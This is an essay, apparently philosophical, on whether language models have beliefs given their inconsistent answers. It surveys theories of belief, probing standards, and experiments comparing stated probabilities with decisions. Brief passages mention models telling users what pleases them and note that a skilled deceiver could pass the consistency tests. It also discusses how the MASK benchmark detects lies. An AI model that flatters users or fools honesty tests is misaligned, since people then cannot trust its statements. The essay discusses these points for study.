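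But Davidson's requirement applies to a person's beliefs as a whole, and a few contradictions don't violate it. In the tests that included the Ajay River, even the worst model systematically contradicted itself on only about one pair of questions in seven. Testers also look for contradictions where they expect to find them. The second premise is therefore harder to establish than it seems from a list of striking failures.

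### What theories of belief require

Coherence matters most on *interpretationism*, the theory of belief held by Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, the hypothesis that the system is rational and has those particular beliefs and desires must predict its actions "sufficiently well".

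For example, if Gemini 2.5 Flash believed that the Ajay River lies north of Salar de Arizaro, it should have answered no to one question and yes to the other. That hypothesis correctly predicts 272 of its 400 answers, or 68%. The hypothesis that it tends to answer no to questions of this kind correctly predicts 324, or 81%. An interpretationist who had only these answers should therefore not credit the model with a belief about which place is further south. But on this theory a contradiction counts against one belief at a time, and the model may well have stable beliefs that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, since its reasoning also placed them there.

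Interpretationists need some requirement of rationality, because otherwise they could explain any behaviour. For example, they could say that a model contradicts itself because it wants to answer no to both questions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* excludes such explanations by assuming that what an agent wants depends only on its action and the state of the world, not on the details of the prompt. It is less clear how much irrationality the theory allows, because "sufficiently well" doesn't set a threshold.

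*Dispositionalism* identifies a belief with a pattern of behaviour and reactions. According to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there when she wants one, say yes if asked and be surprised to find none. What goes on inside her doesn't matter. Schwitzgebel also allows for in-between cases, such as a person who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is repeatedly surprised when members of one race say something clever. It isn't quite right to say that he believes this or that he doesn't. The model that used a false law of gravity to solve problems and then marked the same law as an error seems to be such a case. So on this view, the two premises don't justify flatly denying that models have beliefs, because an inconsistent model has some of the dispositions that make up a belief and lacks others.

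According to *representationalism*, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and has the right effects on the rest of the system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal states that represent the world. One of their examples is a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A classifier used the model's internal activity to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

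Inconsistency is a problem for representationalists too, because a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not have the right effects to be a belief. But contradictory answers are only indirect evidence about such states, since a liar can contradict herself even when her beliefs are consistent.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on language models. An economist can pay people according to how accurate their forecasts are, which gives them a reason to report what they think. A language model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about being paid. But researchers can read and change everything that happens inside a model, which they can't do with a person.

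They are looking for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model then uses to generate text. They set four standards, each of which a mechanism can meet to varying degrees.

| Standard | Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer | Other properties, such as "true and easy to check online", fit the same test questions |
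| Coherence | The marks obey logic and probability, and don't depend on wording | Other properties, such as "most Westerners believe it", are also roughly coherent |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the marks works for every subject | In one study, the marks differed between positive and negative statements about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the marks when it produces text | Nobody knows the model's overall procedure well enough for a complete test |

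The standard of accuracy has a similar purpose to Davidson's *principle of charity*. Davidson held that we can't begin to interpret someone unless we assume most of her beliefs are true, at least on simple matters such as whether it is raining. The standard doesn't extend to subjects like economics or free will, where a believer could easily be wrong and the tester may not know the answer.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. Earlier probes seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement, but the original test statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

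This failure shows only that the probes weren't measuring belief, even though it looks like an incoherent belief. Contradictory answers are ambiguous in a similar way. If a model affirms both a claim and its negation, either it has no settled belief or the questions are a poor way to find the belief it has. Herrmann and Levinstein require coherence in the model's internal representations rather than in its answers, so a model that gives contradictory answers could in principle still meet their requirement.

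Researchers can test whether a model uses its marks of true and false by reversing one and seeing what changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If reversing the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" makes the model recommend the newspaper, the model was probably relying on that mark. The experiments with implanted facts provide related evidence, because training a model on one false fact changed its answers on quite different tasks.

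Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any model meets all four standards. They think attributing beliefs to models would be much less helpful if none did. They also leave open how stable beliefs must be over time, though they suggest that a model should generally keep some of its beliefs when it gets new information within a conversation.

### People are incoherent too

One reply to the argument is that if the first premise requires much coherence, it implies that people have no beliefs. People regularly break the rules of probability, and on the questions about the 2020 election they did so more often than GPT-5. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people's beliefs are imperfect but consider them coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful. Smolin and Wilder similarly argue that people have all the failures that critics cite, such as sensitivity to framing and mismatches between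 stated beliefs and actions.

People are inconsistent too, so having beliefs can't require perfect coherence, but this doesn't show that models are coherent enough to have them. People and models also fail in different ways. Someone who misjudges the probability of a conjunction still knows where she lives, and doesn't change her mind about it when a friend rephrases the question, as a model may. Her going home every evening is also evidence of what she believes. A chatbot's answers are nearly all the evidence we have about whether it has beliefs, so a contradiction in them weakens the case more.

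### Fragments and characters

People can hold contradictory beliefs for years if they never think of them together. Lewis, for example, once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He corrected the conflict when he noticed it, and explained that his beliefs had been in *fragments*, each consistent and each guiding him in different situations.

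Some contradictions in language models fit this description. GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were incoherent across separate sessions but almost perfectly coherent when one prompt contained all the questions. Llama 2 7B could have one fragment for English, in which Canada's capital is Ottawa, and another for Chinese, in which it is Toronto. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly say that a model might track the truth piecemeal. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of them.

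If every wording of a question has its own fragment, any set of answers is consistent within its fragments, and the theory of fragments predicts nothing. A fragment is therefore a useful idea only if it covers many questions. For instance, if Llama's answers in Chinese about Canada's largest city and seat of parliament also fitted the belief that the capital is Toronto, that would be a reason to speak of a Chinese fragment. If they didn't, a failure to recall one word would be the better explanation.

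Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they suggest is that each session produces a different agent. A model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday is, in effect, two agents, and the second has no interest in poetry. A contradiction between sessions would then be a disagreement between two agents with their own beliefs.

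This reply fits cases where the prompts give the model different roles. It's less convincing for the two questions about the Ajay River, which differ only in the order of the names, so neither agent has evidence that the other lacks. It also can't explain contradictions within one session, such as the open ones that DeepSeek-V3.1 produced in most of its number-guessing games.

The second reply is that the model's beliefs are stable but it doesn't always state them. It might have a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and so tell different users different things. That could explain some of the cases where models abandon an answer when a user objects. But neither question about the river hints at what the user would like to hear. And without separate evidence of what the model believes, anyone could explain away any contradiction as a lie.

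Evidence of what a language model believes is hard to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers usually infer an animal's beliefs from what it does and reasonable guesses about what it wants. With language models, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. In an ordinary conversation there is also no clear difference between acting and speaking, so when a model contradicts itself, it isn't obvious what would show which statement it believes.

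### The sceptics' answers

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued since 2022 for more caution about words like "belief". In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he accepted that researchers can use such words as convenient shorthand for computational mechanisms. But he worried that current systems were so convincing that the words would mislead people about what the systems are and can do.

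Many readers took this to mean that a language model only predicts words and therefore can't believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein object that this inference confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, yet people have come to track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

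Shanahan has since rejected the reductionist reading. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" was shorthand for saying that it isn't always appropriate to speak of belief when a model produces a sentence, even where it would be if a person said the same thing. He considers belief to be bound up with behaviour, and he describes a series of increasingly sophisticated systems built around language models, for which the word "belief" needs progressively fewer caveats.

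His position therefore doesn't depend on the argument from inconsistency, and more consistent answers alone wouldn't fully address it. A wider range of behaviour would matter more, and models now show this range when they work as agents. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a task into steps, edit several files, run tests and change their plan when a test fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what the agent believes about the state of the program. If an agent says that a bug is gone but keeps looking for it, an observer has some evidence about which belief it is acting on.

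Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language-model agents have the stable beliefs and desires that interpretationists look for. They think these are harder to find because the user sets the agent's goals, most agents start each session without memories of earlier ones, and training gives agents prompt-dependent tendencies rather than a unified set of aims.

Other sceptical arguments would apply even to a perfectly consistent model. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein treat what the output means and whether the system has a mind as separate questions. A person who reads French sentences aloud without knowing the language may not mean anything by them, but she still has beliefs.

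### Predicting decisions from one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist's question into an experiment. If a model has a degree of belief about a case, the hidden number they infer for that case should explain the model's responses to all 16 prompts. They tested nine models on 500 cases each in kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the forecasting of survey experiments.

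Three of the responses were reports of probability, and 13 were decisions such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the hidden number *z* lies between 0 and 1, and that the stated probability equals *z* on average. For decision *j*, the chance of a yes is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1 - P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1-z}$$

where β*ⱼ* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They also assumed that the responses are independent once *z* is fixed. Everything that the 16 responses to a case have in common must therefore come from that one number.

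They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred the hidden number *z* from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases with different responses that the predictions ordered correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* explained 60–90% of the variation in their responses. Weak models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible formula made almost no difference.

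Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One prompt tells the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another offers a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. The third makes missing a case four times as costly as screening a healthy patient. All three should switch from no to yes at the same point, since a bet that gains *r* points or loses one is worth taking when the probability is above

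$$\frac{1}{r+1}$$

GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, came closest to switching at the right probability. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the framing, and often bet only at a higher probability. The higher threshold might reflect caution about risk rather than inconsistency.

For strong models, the predictions also held for kinds of decision and whole domains that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit the formula. This matters because a formula fitted to enough examples can predict behaviour without describing anything like a belief. If the number were a degree of belief, we would expect the predictions to carry over from kidney disease to a party game, as they did.

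These results are good evidence against the second premise for the strongest models, at least on tasks like these. But the experiment tests only some kinds of coherence, because the reports all concern the probability of the same event, never of its opposite. A model could give a patient a 70% chance of having the disease, and in another session a 70% chance of not having it, without lowering its score.

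A simple program could also do very well in the experiment. If it calculated a risk from a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, reported it and compared it with whatever threshold it was given, one number would predict all its responses perfectly. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that interpretationism is compatible with very simple creatures having beliefs and desires, so an interpretationist can accept that the program has beliefs. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt interpretationism, which would make the experiment weaker evidence about whether models have beliefs.

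Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do, but add that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything. They take no position on whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. They note that they studied only single decisions with two possible outcomes.

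### Whether a stated probability explains a decision

Smolin and Wilder infer a belief from many responses. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues ask whether the probability a model states could be the belief it acts on. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The model stated the probability of the condition in one session, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

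All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, because the action helped predict the truth even when the stated probability was known. On average, adding the action reduced the error in predicting the truth by about 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and by 15% for Llama, although some of the smaller reductions could be due to chance.

The second test is whether decisions change with the stated probability. As the probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Of the 16 combinations, nine clearly passed, six were borderline, and one (Llama on fever) failed.

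Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when an approximately rational agent who held the stated belief could have behaved in the same way. Read strictly, their results imply that none of these models acted on exactly the probability it stated. But a very small inaccuracy in the stated probability is enough to fail the first test. Suppose a model's degrees of belief in two cases are 18% and 22%, and it rounds both to 20% when asked. If it treats only patients above 20%, its actions reveal a difference between the cases that its statements don't, even though it has a belief about each.

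Rounding can't explain every mismatch. For example, some models often bet against their own stated probabilities in experiments by Pal and colleagues.

Passing wouldn't prove that a model has the belief either. A model that acts at random and states random probabilities passes the first test, and a skilled enough deceiver could pass both. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving it.

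Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models followed the rule of total probability on the same tasks. The models broke it by more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the tests of action didn't necessarily do well here. The researchers argue that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't obey all the laws of probability. If so, the first premise needs qualifying, because a belief can guide action in a regular way even when it isn't fully consistent with the believer's other beliefs.

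### Moore's paradox

Stating something while denying that one believes it is a special kind of inconsistency. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that by asserting the first half, the speaker implies that she believes it, and the second half denies this.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether 12 models understand this. They wrote 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and followed each with "but I don't believe that" (as in Moore's sentences), "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models judged whether a speaker who said each sentence made sense. Overall, the models, like people, accepted the sentences with "that's okay" most often, Moore's sentences less often and the outright contradictions least often.

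The models took account of context and hadn't just memorised a form of words. When Robin read the first half of a sentence aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, the models with reasoning accepted the whole sentence 53 percentage points more often. They were right to, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it. The worksheet made hardly any difference to sentences that were already acceptable.

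Zheng and colleagues then examined how the models reached these judgments. They asked each model what Robin might say in each of 12 situations. They also asked which of the situations she could be in if she had said one of Moore's sentences. A model that reasons about speakers should give matching answers, but most of the models chose situations in which, according to their other answers, Robin wouldn't say the sentence. Reasoning made this mismatch more common. The written reasoning often referred to the paradox, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in over 89% of cases.

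Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not a requirement on speakers. This is plausible, although written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer. This conclusion has limited bearing on whether models have beliefs, because the models were judging Robin's sentences, not making assertions of their own. Having beliefs also doesn't require being able to explain the paradox, since a child can believe it is raining long before she can explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence.

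### The weights or the conversation

Whether conflicting answers count as inconsistency also depends on what holds the beliefs. If the model's weights hold them, every conversation expresses the beliefs of the same believer, and a conflict between conversations is a contradiction. If each conversation has its own beliefs, two conversations can disagree without either being inconsistent, just as two people can.

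Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes the second view. He describes the things we talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". The prefix leaves open whether the beliefs are real. In his view, quasi-agents are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. This fits how the software works, since different machines can produce successive replies in one conversation and the same machine can serve many conversations.

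Goldstein and Levinstein mention another reason to focus on the conversation. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence. A model's weights stay fixed after training, but evidence in a prompt does change its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights may contain only lasting representations that guide the model's behavior, and that its beliefs may be in the activity a particular prompt produces.

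Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a case came from which piece of reasoning it had written. The facts of the case were the same every time, so these differences arose by chance as the model sampled its words. This helps to show how much a single conversation contributes to the probability a model states.

The figure leaves out the differences between cases, so it doesn't mean that half of a model's belief comes from its reasoning. Suppose the probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between cases and 10 within a case. The variances are then 400 and 100. If reasoning accounts for half of the variance within a case, it accounts for only 10% of the total variance.

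In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder gave the models all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Responses that followed one piece helped predict responses that followed another, but responses that followed the same piece were generally better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin. So the weights and the case seem to roughly determine what a model believes, and its reasoning in a particular session then shifts those beliefs. Smolin and Wilder expect that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's, but they leave open which of the two is the believer. They ran these experiments on only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, neither among the strongest.

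Whether beliefs belong to the model or to each conversation matters for tests of honesty. The MASK benchmark compares a model's neutral answers with statements it makes under pressure. This comparison can reveal a lie only if the belief carries over from one session to the other. If each conversation has its own beliefs, a false statement under pressure might be sincere. Assuming that the belief carries over is fairly safe for a fact that the model states the same way every time, but much less safe for a probability that depends on the reasoning it happened to write.
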